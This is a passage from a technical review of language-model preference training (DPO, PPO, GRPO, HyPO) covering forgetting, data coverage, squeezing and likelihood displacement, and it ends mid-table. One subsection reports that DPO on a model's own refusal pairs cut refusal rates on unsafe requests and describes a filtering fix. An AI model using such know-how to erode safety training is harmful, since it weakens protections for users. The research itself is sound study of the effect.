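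However, the forward-KL samples in this simulation came only from the new peak. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves for a similar model that forward KL on new data alone is lowest when the old peak has zero weight. Reverse KL keeps the old peak if the target includes it, and supervised training can avoid the problem by mixing in old data. The difference in forgetting therefore depends on each method's target as well as the KL direction. The simulation also used a learning rate of 0.15 for forward KL and 0.01 for reverse KL. At 0.01, forward KL failed to learn the new peak. Reverse KL also began to forget when the new peak was farther away.

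The analogy with language models is also loose because the simulation treats old and new knowledge as competing responses to one prompt. The forgetting experiments test old abilities on different prompts, which neither method uses in training.

### Removing the penalty and the baseline

Chen and colleagues' experiments with language models are more informative. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on IFEval, MMLU (general knowledge) and Countdown (arithmetic puzzles). "Gain" is the improvement on the trained task in percentage points, and "loss" is the average drop on other tasks, so a negative loss is an improvement.

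| Trained on | Supervised fine-tuning | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, gain | 25.2 | 17.8 | 18.4 |
| IFEval, loss | 27.8 | 7.7 | 3.4 |
| MMLU, gain | 11.1 | 8.6 | 14.6 |
| MMLU, loss | 38.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Countdown, gain | 25.5 | 7.5 | 60.4 |
| Countdown, loss | 36.4 | −0.8 | −0.5 |

This version of REINFORCE has no baseline, so its reward term only raises the probability of correct responses. Models trained with it still forgot little, which agrees with the result for 1–0 Reinforce. On Countdown they also learned little, so less forgetting would be expected, but on MMLU they gained almost as much as with supervised fine-tuning. Removing GRPO's KL penalty also made little difference, except when the Llama models were trained on IFEval.

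The model's samples did not have to be fully fresh to limit forgetting. Chen and colleagues had Qwen models generate new responses at the start of each pass through the data, then fine-tuned the models on the correct responses. This matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with little or no forgetting. This fits the semi-online DPO experiments, where refreshing the samples occasionally was often enough.

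Generating the responses only once, from the starting model, did not prevent forgetting. After training on its own correct MMLU responses, Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks, more than the 28.9 it lost after training on a larger model's responses. The theory of Shenfeld and colleagues does not easily explain this, since correct responses from the starting model are samples from the always-correct distribution nearest to that model. Yet D reached 39.3, compared with 4.1 under GRPO. The model may have overfitted to the particular responses in the data, which included at most five per prompt.

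D was also a weaker predictor here. Its correlation with forgetting across models, methods and tasks was 0.52, which explains about 27% of the variation. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a case in which reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities than supervised fine-tuning did, despite a larger KL divergence.

### The learning rate as a rival explanation

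*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) challenges the idea that offline data cause the forgetting. It repeated the case in which Chen and colleagues saw the most forgetting, Llama 3.1 8B trained on MMLU. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, supervised fine-tuning matched GRPO's accuracy with essentially no loss on other tasks. On a tool-use task, these settings lowered new-task accuracy by 1.0 point and reduced the loss on old abilities by 9.3 points.

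Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate when training models on their own earlier responses, but accuracy on the new task suffered even with more passes through the data. Smaller batches may explain the different outcome, because they allow more updates per pass. The result is harder to apply to *RL's Razor*, where Shenfeld and colleagues had already varied both the learning rate and the batch size, though their lowest learning rate may still have been too high.

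In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) varied the source of the responses, the KL direction and the learning rate separately. They trained 1-billion-parameter Llama students to match the next-token probabilities of 8-billion-parameter teachers, on responses generated by either the student or the teacher. At the lower learning rate, average scores on other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a learning rate five times higher, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, regardless of which model generated the responses or which KL direction the loss used.

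The KL direction affected accuracy on the task itself. Forward KL reached 71% to 73% in every condition, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72% and did better on the student's own responses. On-policy responses also improved results on harder Countdown puzzles by 10 to 15 points under both directions. This comparison separates the effects of sampling and KL direction more cleanly than any other work on forgetting. But a teacher that supplies probabilities for every token gives much more detailed feedback than a reward or a preference label, so the result may not apply to DPO and PPO.

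Other results still favour on-policy training. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) found that its on-policy method caused less forgetting than supervised training on responses from the same self-teacher. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that replacing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning caused heavy forgetting in robot-control models.

But on-policy sampling alone does not prevent forgetting. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on five tasks in a row. With GRPO, average accuracy fell from 59.3% just after training on each task to 48.5% by the end of the sequence. Supervised fine-tuning fell further, from 62.8% to 40.3%. With GSPO, another online method, accuracy fell by 14.1 points. Penalizing changes to the weights that had moved most during earlier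 tasks cut the fall to 2.4 points.

Luo and colleagues also prove that the KL divergence between the old and new policies on earlier tasks limits how much performance on those tasks can fall. A divergence measured on new prompts, such as D, does not guarantee this limit unless the tasks are similar.

### Forgetting under DPO

Most of this evidence compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. DPO usually trains on fixed responses, like supervised fine-tuning, but it has a negative gradient and a reference policy, like reinforcement learning. If offline data were the main cause of forgetting, DPO should forget about as much as supervised fine-tuning, as SimPO did.

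In practice, DPO seems to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) trained seven models with 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal and medical data and tracked changes in knowledge, behaviour and instruction following. DPO caused milder losses than supervised fine-tuning, even though it used 126,000 pairs, compared with 60,000 supervised examples. When applied after supervised fine-tuning, it partly restored what the model had lost. *Thomson* (2026) likewise reports that supervised fine-tuning could quickly degrade general abilities while DPO was much more robust, and it uses DPO to prepare its model for reinforcement learning.

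On-policy sampling cannot explain why one offline method forgets less than another. The reference policy, the negative gradient, smaller updates or the data themselves could explain it, but neither report isolates the effect of any one of these. Neither report compares DPO's forgetting with that of an online method, so the evidence that on-policy sampling is why PPO might forget less than DPO remains indirect.

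DPO can also erase earlier preference training. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) applied DPO to one preference objective after another and found effects ranging from forgetting in both directions to improvement on the earlier objective. The outcome depended on how the objectives were related and how strong their training signals were.

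## Responses that the preference data do not contain

Forgetting shows up on prompts outside the training data. Training on a fixed set of responses can also fail on the training prompts, by moving probability to responses that the data do not contain. Each term of the DPO loss involves the probabilities of only two responses, and all other responses affect it only because probabilities add up to 1.

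### Two policies with the same loss

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 under the reference policy. The data contain a single pair, in which A is preferred to B, and β is 1. The reference probabilities of A and B are equal, so they cancel, and the DPO loss is log(1 + π(B)/π(A)).

| | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL(π ‖ π₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
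| Reference policy | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.105 | 0.29 |
| Policy 2 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 1.18 |

Both policies make A nine times as likely as B, so they have the same loss. But policy 2 puts 90% of its probability on C, which nobody has judged, and makes the preferred response much less likely than it was before training.

DPO's derivation includes a KL penalty, but the penalty doesn't rule out policy 2, because every policy is the exact optimum for some reward function. Policy 1 is the target policy if C's reward is 0.6 below A's, and policy 2 is the target policy if it is 3.0 above. Under Bradley–Terry, a gap of 3.0 means that people would prefer C to A 95% of the time, which the data neither support nor contradict.

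Online RLHF has to give C an explicit reward. If the reward model scores A, B and C at 1.1, −1.1 and 0, the objective J is 0.41 for policy 1 and −1.09 for policy 2. A model at policy 2 would write C nine times out of ten and each time receive a penalty of log(0.90/0.20), or 1.5, with no reward to offset it, so training would make C less likely. But if the reward model mistakenly scored C at 4.1, online training would also move the model toward policy 2.

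The example shows which policies the loss allows, but not which one training reaches. When each response has its own logit, DPO's gradient raises A's logit, lowers B's and leaves C's unchanged. Training that starts from the reference policy then reaches the same loss at probabilities of 0.78, 0.09 and 0.13 for A, B and C. It would reach policy 2 only if updates on A and B also raised C's logit, which can happen in a network that shares weights between responses.

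### Every PPO solution minimizes the DPO loss

Xu and colleagues, whose benchmarks favoured a well-tuned PPO, also prove that every policy PPO can find with a reward model fitted to the preference data minimizes the DPO loss, but that this loss is also minimized by some policies PPO cannot find.

The first half follows from the closed form of the optimal policy. If a reward model minimizes its loss, the implicit reward of its optimal policy equals the model's reward up to a constant, so the policy's DPO loss equals the reward model's loss. No policy can have a lower DPO loss, because any policy's implicit reward is itself a possible reward function.

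The second half relies on a counterexample with three responses, which have probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 under the reference policy. The data contain one pair, with the first response preferred to the second. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the second response has zero probability, so a policy with probabilities 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimizes it. PPO cannot produce this policy, because the KL penalty is infinite for any policy that gives the third response a nonzero probability.

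This half of the proof requires the reference policy to give some response zero probability. A language model gives every response a nonzero probability, so any policy π that minimizes the DPO loss is also the optimum for the reward β log(π/π₀), which minimizes the reward model's loss. If the reward model can represent any function, the two methods have the same set of solutions. A difference between them must therefore come from the rewards that a trained reward model gives to unseen responses, or from which of the many solutions training reaches.

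Xu and colleagues also ran an experiment with simple neural networks, eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23, although the preference data did not contain it. The reward model overrated some missing responses too, but PPO gave them low probability, which the paper attributes to the KL penalty.

### Global and partial coverage

The counterexample also assumes that labellers never prefer the second response, which requires an infinite gap in reward. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, drop this assumption and prove a separation between DPO and RLHF when rewards are bounded. They use two definitions of coverage, stated here for data sampled from the reference policy:

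- Global coverage holds with constant M if π(y)/π₀(y) ≤ M for every policy π and every response y.
- Partial coverage, in the version they use, requires π(y)/π₀(y) ≤ M_ε only for policies with KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ ε.

Global coverage requires π₀(y) to be at least 1/M for every response, because a policy can put all its probability on any one response. M must then be at least the number of possible responses, which is more than a billion for two-token responses with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The partial constant M_ε is never larger than M, but it can still be huge. For example, a policy with a KL divergence of 1 from the reference can give a response a probability of 10% even when that is more than 20,000 times its probability under the reference.

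The negative result for DPO is that, without global coverage, some policy has J = −∞ even though its implicit reward is accurate on the data, with a mean squared error of at most δ over the reference policy's responses. The proof again uses three responses, only two of which the reference policy can produce. Suppose Z is 1 and the implicit reward is too low by √δ for both. The policy then gives each of them exp(−√δ/β) times its target probability and gives the remaining probability to the third response. At β = 0.1, a reward error of 0.05 gives the third response 39% of the probability, and the KL penalty is infinite because the reference policy cannot produce that response.

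The argument also works if the reference policy gives the third response a small nonzero probability. If that probability is one in a million and the response's true reward is 0, the mean squared error hardly changes, but the policy's shortfall in J is about 0.48, nearly ten times the error in the reward.

With global coverage, DPO's shortfall is at most of order M√δ. RLHF needs only partial coverage if the reward model's scores stay between −R and R. The optimal policy for those scores does at least as well as the reference policy, whose score is at least −R, while its own average reward is at most R. Its KL penalty therefore cannot exceed 2R, which gives

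KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ 2R/β.

The shortfall is then of order M_ε√δ, where ε = 2R/β and δ is the reward model's error. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL divergence can be as large as 20, so the guarantee may be very weak in practice.

The theorem assumes that RLHF finds the exact optimum for its reward model, so the theorem does not describe what PPO gains from each sample. The result depends on bounded rewards as much as on online sampling. Song and colleagues point out that RLHF fails on the same example if the reward model can give the third response an unlimited reward. They also show that DPO would have RLHF's guarantee if it were restricted to policies with KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ 2R/β. KL(π ‖ π₀) is an average over the policy's own responses, so enforcing this limit directly during training requires online samples.

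### Adding unlabelled online samples to DPO

Hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which Song and colleagues propose, adds this missing control to DPO. It minimizes

L_DPO + λ KL(π ‖ π₀),

using the fixed preference pairs for the first term and the policy's own responses for the second. Nobody labels the new responses, and there is no reward model. The table compares HyPO with DPO on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, and on two chat benchmarks. MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations out of 10.

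| | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, win rate on summaries | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Pythia 1.4B, KL(π ‖ π₀) | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B, win rate on summaries | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B, KL(π ‖ π₀) | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, MT-Bench | 7.75 | 8.09 |

DPO and HyPO used the same preference labels, so HyPO's gains cannot come from new judgements. The gain for the larger Pythia model is more reliable, because the smaller model's win rates varied by about 2.5 points between runs. On MT-Bench, HyPO mainly avoided lowering Llama 3's score, which was 8.10 before training. When training ran for five passes over the summaries instead of one, HyPO also stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO did.

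HyPO adds a second penalty to DPO's, so some of the gain may come from stronger regularization in general. Comparing HyPO with DPO at the same KL divergence, reached by raising DPO's β, would help settle this. HyPO also had a lower win rate on summaries than PPO, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may not explain all of online RLHF's advantage. Tang and colleagues trained offline on all the responses from an online run, in shuffled order, and this usually did little better than ordinary offline training, which also suggests that other factors matter.

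### When an unseen response deserves the probability

Moving probability to unseen responses can be the right outcome. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses, each described by two features: (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Their printed reward function makes the unseen third response the worst, which contradicts their conclusion, but swapping its two coefficients fixes the argument and gives rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. Comparisons between the first two responses then show that the second feature is valuable, so a model that scores responses by their features can correctly rank the third highest.

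If the reference policy gives the three responses equal probability and β is 1, the target policy gives the third response a probability of 99%. The probability of the second response falls to 1%, even though it wins nearly every comparison in the data. DPO can find this policy without training on the third response.

In a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features, the data did not contain the best response. Both DPO and an online method raised its probability, while the preferred responses in the data became less likely. In another simulation, the data were missing half of the responses and gave no information about them, because responses shared no features. DPO still raised the average probability of the missing responses. This does not always happen, since C lost probability in the three-response example when each response had its own logit.

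### How pushing down an unlikely response changes the others

The coverage results show which policies are possible, but they don't explain why training would move toward the bad ones. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) proposes a mechanism, the squeezing effect, to explain why long offline DPO runs make even the preferred responses less likely.

Suppose each response has its own logit, and one step of size η lowers the log-probability of a rejected response y_l. For any other response y, the log-probability changes by approximately

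η × [ π(y) + π(y_l) − S ], where S = Σ π(y)² over all responses.

When π(y_l) is close to zero, responses with a probability above S become more likely and the rest become less likely. The table shows these changes, as multiples of η, for a policy with four responses and S = 0.46.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
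| Change when response 4 is rejected | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.36 | −1.44 |
| Change when response 1 is rejected | −0.26 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

Rejecting response 4 frees up almost no probability, but it still moves probability from responses 2 and 3 to response 1. If response 2 or 3 were the preferred one, this part of the update would make it less likely. Rejecting response 1 instead makes all the others more likely.

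The effect should therefore be milder when the rejected response comes from the model itself, because a model's own responses tend to be likely. Online DPO still lowers the probability of rejected responses, but only ones that the model currently produces.

DPO also pushes the preferred response up. If each response has its own logit, this exactly cancels the effect that pushing the rejected response down has on all other responses. But language models write one token at a time, so the cancellation applies directly only where the two responses first differ. After that point, the preceding text is different for each response, so predictions along the rejected response receive only the downward push. Shared weights can carry this change to other text.

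DPO's weight σ(−m) ought to limit this by shrinking as the policy learns a pair, but it shrinks slowly when β is small. With β = 0.1, the rejected response can become 22,000 times less likely relative to the preferred one before the margin reaches 1. By then the weight has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.27. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, likewise attributes the squeezing effect to rejected responses that are already easy to rule out. DPO's weight often fails to suppress their part of the gradient.

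### Changing the source of each response in a pair

If squeezing is the problem, the source of the rejected response should matter more than that of the preferred one. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) varied the two separately in *3D-Properties*, training two Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems. The preferred answers came from either the model itself or the data set's solutions, and the rejected answers came from either the model itself or Qwen1.5-7B. The table shows how often GPT-4 gave the trained model full marks, averaged over two test sets.

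| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | Before DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Own | Own | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Outside | Own | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Own | Outside | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Outside | Outside | 26.8% | 46.6% |

The smaller model's results fit the prediction. Switching to outside rejected answers lowered the score by 8.8 points when the preferred answers were the model's own and by 6.0 when they were not. Switching to outside preferred answers lowered it by only 4.3 points when the rejected answers were the model's own and by 1.5 when they were not. The rejected answers also lost probability most slowly when both answers were the model's own.

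The larger model's results fit less well. Training entirely on outside answers brought it within a point of its best score, and when the preferred answers came from the data set, outside rejected answers worked better than its own. Answer quality could also be a cause in both cases, because the outside rejected answers came from an older, weaker model and may have contained mistakes that the trained model no longer made.

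Yan and colleagues give a different theoretical reason for these problems. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the two probabilities and find that the gradient for the rejected response grows without limit as its probability approaches zero. This growth does not carry over to the network's weights, because a change in the weights moves a small probability by a proportionally small amount. The two effects cancel, leaving equal coefficients on the two log-probabilities.

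### Preferred responses that lose probability

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) study what they call likelihood displacement, in which the preferred responses become less likely on average while the loss falls. They call the displacement catastrophic when the probability shifts to much worse responses.

Training on one prompt and two single-word responses can make the preferred response less likely and words outside the pair more likely. Researchers trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never" in response to a statement. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" became more likely.

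The model represents the text so far as a vector h and computes each token's logit as the dot product W·h, where W is a vector specific to that token. A DPO step moves h in the direction of W(preferred) − W(rejected), which also changes the logits of tokens outside the pair.

A made-up example with two-number vectors shows how the opposite answer can gain. The first number represents agreement and the second emphasis, so "Yes" is (1, 0), "No" is (−1, 0) and "Never" is (−2, 1). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves h in the direction (1, −1), which changes the logits in proportion to 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −3 for "Never". The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but "Yes" gains the most because "Never" is the stronger form of disagreement. Training also adjusts the token vectors, which favours the preferred token, so the result depends on which effect is larger.

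For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure the similarity within a pair by the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = H(y_w)·H(y_l) − H(y_w)·H(y_w),

where H(y) is the sum of the model's internal vectors h over the tokens of a response. They trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The higher the score, the more probability the preferred responses lost, and with the lowest scores they became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the loss.

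The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench and had each model write two responses to each. They then ran DPO on these pairs, preferring refusals to compliance and using a preference model to break ties. Refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. They fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

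For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so DPO lowered the probability of one refusal to favour another, much like "Never" and "No". Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop in refusals and raised the refusal rate. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised the refusal rate less.

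The pairs that caused displacement came from the model being trained, while pairs written by other models and labelled by humans caused none. A model's own rejected responses are therefore not always safer. The model gives them enough probability to limit squeezing, but they can also be very similar to the preferred responses. But the data stayed fixed during training. Fully online DPO would begin to sample harmful answers as they became more likely, and the labeller would reject them whenever the other response was a refusal. The experiment did not test whether this would reverse the damage.

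### Why this is not mode-covering

Squeezing and displacement can take probability away from the preferred response and concentrate it on responses that do not have high probability under the target policy, which is the opposite of mode-covering.

In the three-response example, the rewards are 1.1, −1.1 and 0, and the target policy has probabilities of 0.78, 0.09 and 0.13. Policy 1 is 0.02 from this target in both forward and reverse KL. Policy 2 is 1.63 away in forward KL and 1.52 away in reverse KL. Minimizing forward KL would therefore penalize policy 2 just as heavily as minimizing reverse KL.

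Ji and colleagues' theorem does not conflict with this, because it lets the number of responses per prompt grow without limit. With that many responses, C would make up about a fifth of the samples from the reference policy, and each sample would contribute to the loss. DPO resembles forward KL only when the data cover everything the reference policy can write. Policy 2 is possible because C is missing from the data. Missing responses may also explain why DPO put too much probability on unlikely film-review completions in Ji and colleagues' plots, even if DPO has no tendency to cover modes.

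### Weighting old pairs by how likely they are now

A remedy that works can help to identify the cause. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, begin with how DPO keeps a policy near its reference. For small margins, the loss on a pair is approximately

−log σ(m) ≈ log 2 − m/2 + m²/8.

The second term widens the margin and the third restrains it. When the policy generates both responses and is still close to the reference, the average gradient of m² is proportional to the gradient of KL(π ‖ π₀). With fixed data, the third term instead limits how much log(π/π₀) varies among the responses in the data. Policy 2 gives A and B exactly one-eighth of their probabilities under policy 1. This leaves the variation unchanged, so the third term does not penalize the move from policy 1 to policy 2.

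The proposed correction multiplies each pair's loss by

w = [π(y_w)/π₀(y_w)] × [π(y_l)/π₀(y_l)],

which makes pairs from the reference policy count as though the current policy had written them. The weights can become extreme, so Nguyen and colleagues cap them. (Their printed formula sets a minimum weight, but the text describes a maximum.) For the pair A and B, the weight is 0.36 under policy 1 and 0.006 under policy 2. As the policy moves away from the data, training on the pair almost stops.

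In tests on Reddit summaries with Llama 3.2 3B and a separate reward model as the judge, DPO at β = 0.01 reached its best win rate after 30% to 40% of the data and then got worse. The weighted version held steady or kept improving, and its KL divergence from the reference policy levelled off at about 30. At β = 0.1, the weighted version moved further from the reference policy than the other methods but had a higher win rate.

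Gains elsewhere were smaller. On dialogue, the weighted version beat the data set's preferred responses in 74.0% of GPT-4's comparisons, compared with 71.1% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, its win rate was 6.3%, compared with 5.8% for DPO and 6.9% for χPO, which penalizes departures from the reference policy more strongly.

Weighting the pairs differently adds no information about C, which never appears in the data. Nguyen and colleagues compare the effect of the weights to stopping training early. Their results therefore suggest that some of the damage comes from continuing to train on pairs the policy has moved away from, and that an offline method can avoid this part of the damage without new samples.

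A more direct remedy is to weaken the push on rejected responses. Yan and colleagues used a separate β for each response, keeping it at 0.1 for the preferred response and lowering it for the rejected one. On a poetry task, lowering the rejected response's β below about 0.08 brought no consistent improvement. They suggest that the method then becomes too similar to supervised fine-tuning and loses the benefit of comparing responses.

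### Output formats across values of β

Most unseen responses are hard to classify as good or bad, but a broken output format is easy to detect. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, a model must answer requests such as "make it warmer" with a pair of coordinates. The table shows how often two sizes of Qwen2.5 followed the format on types of requests not seen in training.

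| β | DPO, 0.5B | DPO, 1.5B | GRPO, 0.5B | GRPO, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 98% | 10% | 94% | 100% |

The rejected responses in the DPO pairs could include malformed outputs, but only ones the starting model had written. The paper's explanation is that the policy can drift into new kinds of malformed output that a fixed data set does not penalize. GRPO penalized malformed outputs as the model produced them, which was enough to keep the format even without a KL penalty. HyPO, by contrast, applies a KL penalty to the model's own samples but does not judge their quality.

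The smaller model followed the format more often after DPO as β rose, as the coverage explanation predicts. For the larger model, the rate of following the format fell from 69% to 10% between β = 0.5 and β = 1.0. The paper suggests that too strong a penalty can stop a model from learning the format. At β = 0, the standard DPO loss is constant and has no gradient, so the results there are not informative about DPO.

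In some runs of the same experiments, DPO followed GRPO and used rejected responses sampled from the GRPO-trained model. With β at 1.0, the larger model followed the format every time in four of five runs and 78% of the time in the fifth. The smaller model's rate ranged from 73% to 100%. DPO could therefore make a model less reliable at following a format it had already learned.

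## Whether the separate reward model explains the gap

When developers train the reward model in online RLHF on the same preference pairs that DPO uses, its scores add no information about human preferences. This follows from the data processing inequality, which states that processing data can't add information about its source. Sampling from the policy adds no information either, because the policy already contains the probabilities it samples from. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, therefore ask why training a reward model first should work better than fitting the policy directly.

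The inequality limits what an ideal learner could learn from the data, but a reward model could still affect how much a particular network learns from a limited number of pairs.

### When both routes lead to the same policy

A reward model gives a complete response a single score, while DPO's implicit reward is a sum over the response's tokens. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the reward model and the implicit reward can express the same reward functions, and training finds the exact optimum, then online RLHF and DPO give the same policies, regardless of how many preference pairs there are or which responses they cover.

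The proof is short in the simplest case, with β = 1 and no reference policy. Both methods minimize the same loss over the same set of functions, so the best reward model has the form r(y) = log π̂(y), where π̂ is the best direct fit. RLHF then maximizes average reward plus entropy, which is the same as minimizing

KL(π ‖ exp(r)/Z) = KL(π ‖ π̂),

since exp(log π̂) is π̂ and Z is 1. The minimum is zero, at π = π̂. With a reference policy, the proof also assumes that the network can represent the best unrestricted policies.

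On this account, both methods start by minimizing the forward KL between recorded and predicted preferences, not between the target and the policy. RLHF then uses the reward model to train the policy by minimizing a reverse KL. Under the theorem's conditions, this second step does not change the result, so any gap must come from a condition that fails in practice.

### A gap with the same loss

Swamy and colleagues tested for the gap by training Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using the DPO loss throughout. They built the reward model by adding one layer to the fine-tuned model that the policy also started from, and trained it on the same preference pairs. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new pair. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports how often GPT-4o preferred each model's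 summaries to human-written ones, averaged over three runs.

| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The policy generated all the summaries for these "online" runs before training began, so the runs were on-policy only at the start. Lanchantin and colleagues would count this as offline training. The lead of about 6 points in the fourth row therefore shows that pairs generated by the starting model and labelled by a reward model can beat human-labelled pairs from other models, but it does not show that continual sampling helps.

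Swamy and colleagues considered five explanations for the gap before proposing their own. They rejected the idea that on-policy samples are valuable in themselves, arguing that such samples add no information. But redundant samples could still have a computational benefit by making a good policy easier to find. To test this, they more than doubled the number of prompts for online DPO. The win rate rose by only half a point, though 93,000 prompts may already have been enough.

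They argue against the coverage explanation by pointing out that HyPO's extra KL penalty does not close the gap to online methods, that SimPO works well with no reference policy, and that their online and offline runs used the same penalty. The last argument is weak, because DPO's penalty constrains a policy better when the training responses resemble the policy's own outputs.

Another possible explanation was that reward models make better use of varied data. Swamy and colleagues built a narrower data set, in which the fine-tuned model wrote two summaries per post and GPT-4o chose the better one. Offline DPO then won 56.8% of comparisons. Online DPO won 58.8% when it started from the fine-tuned model and 65.2% when it started from the offline DPO model, which wrote new summaries for it to train on. The advantage therefore did not depend on varied data. But the first online run's lead shrank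 from 6.4 points to 2.0 once the offline pairs also came from the fine-tuned model. The labeller had changed too, so the source of the responses may not be the only reason the lead shrank.

They could not reject the fifth explanation, that reward models generalize better than policies do. On unseen pairs, the 1.4-billion-parameter reward model had a validation likelihood of 0.593, compared with 0.526 for DPO's implicit reward and 0.5 for guessing. Some of this difference may reflect confidence, since β was only 0.05, and the reward model trained at ten times the learning rate. But the reward model was also better at picking the best of up to 25 summaries, which depends only on how it ranks them. Tang and colleagues found that policies that classified pairs better did not write better responses, but this may not apply to a separate reward model, which only has to judge responses.

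### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that recognizing a good response is easier than producing one (a generation–verification gap). They give the example of a maze, where a model can judge a finished route just by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but has to know which way to turn at every point to produce one.

A similar problem arises at each token in a language model, because the target policy's next-token probabilities depend on every possible continuation. DPO fits the policy directly, so it has to learn this dependence from the preference pairs. A reward model only has to learn r, and reinforcement learning then turns r into token probabilities without more human judgements.

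Swamy and colleagues' explanation requires that networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, as many deep learning studies suggest. The reward model would then learn a fairly simple reward function, and RLHF would search only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches among all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF gives the same result as fitting a policy from the smaller set directly to the preference data, provided the network can represent the policies in that set. The reward model would then contribute a preference for simple explanations of the data, which does not violate the data processing inequality. The theorem does not establish that human preferences are simple or that reward models favour simple functions.

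Some evidence suggests that judging summaries is relatively simple. Using a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model to pick summaries for a 6.9-billion-parameter policy worked almost as well as using a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. Ivison and colleagues similarly gained little on average from a much larger reward model.

If this explanation is right, the online advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways with the 1.4-billion-parameter model:

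- **Two-word summaries** leave little to plan, which makes writing easier. Online DPO raised the offline DPO model's win rate from 21.9% to 23.2%, compared with a gain of 9.6 points on full-length summaries.
- **Overlap with a hidden reference** makes judging harder. The reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one that the model cannot see. Online DPO scored 0.352 and offline DPO 0.354, while a second pass of offline DPO reached 0.358.

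Both results fit the prediction, but other explanations fit them too. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed data set covers a larger share of them, and the coverage explanation therefore also predicts a smaller gap. In the second test, a reward model without access to the reference may label new summaries badly.

If this explanation is right, the gap should also vanish with unlimited data, because enough pairs would determine the right policy everywhere. In the original version of their paper, Swamy and colleagues varied how much of the preference data they used and found a steady gap of 10 to 12 points. They suggest that reward models also become more complex with more data but stay simpler than the matching policies. That is possible, but if so, the prediction is hard to test with data sets of ordinary size.

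### Four cases of limited models

The equivalence theorem assumes that rewards and policies are equally expressive. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) study cases where the reward model, the policy, or both cannot represent the right answer. They assume unlimited data and exact optimization, and judge each policy by J under the true reward.

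| | The policy can represent the target | The policy cannot represent the target |
|---|---|---|
| **The reward model can represent the true reward** | RLHF and DPO both reach the target | RLHF finds the best available policy, and DPO may do worse |
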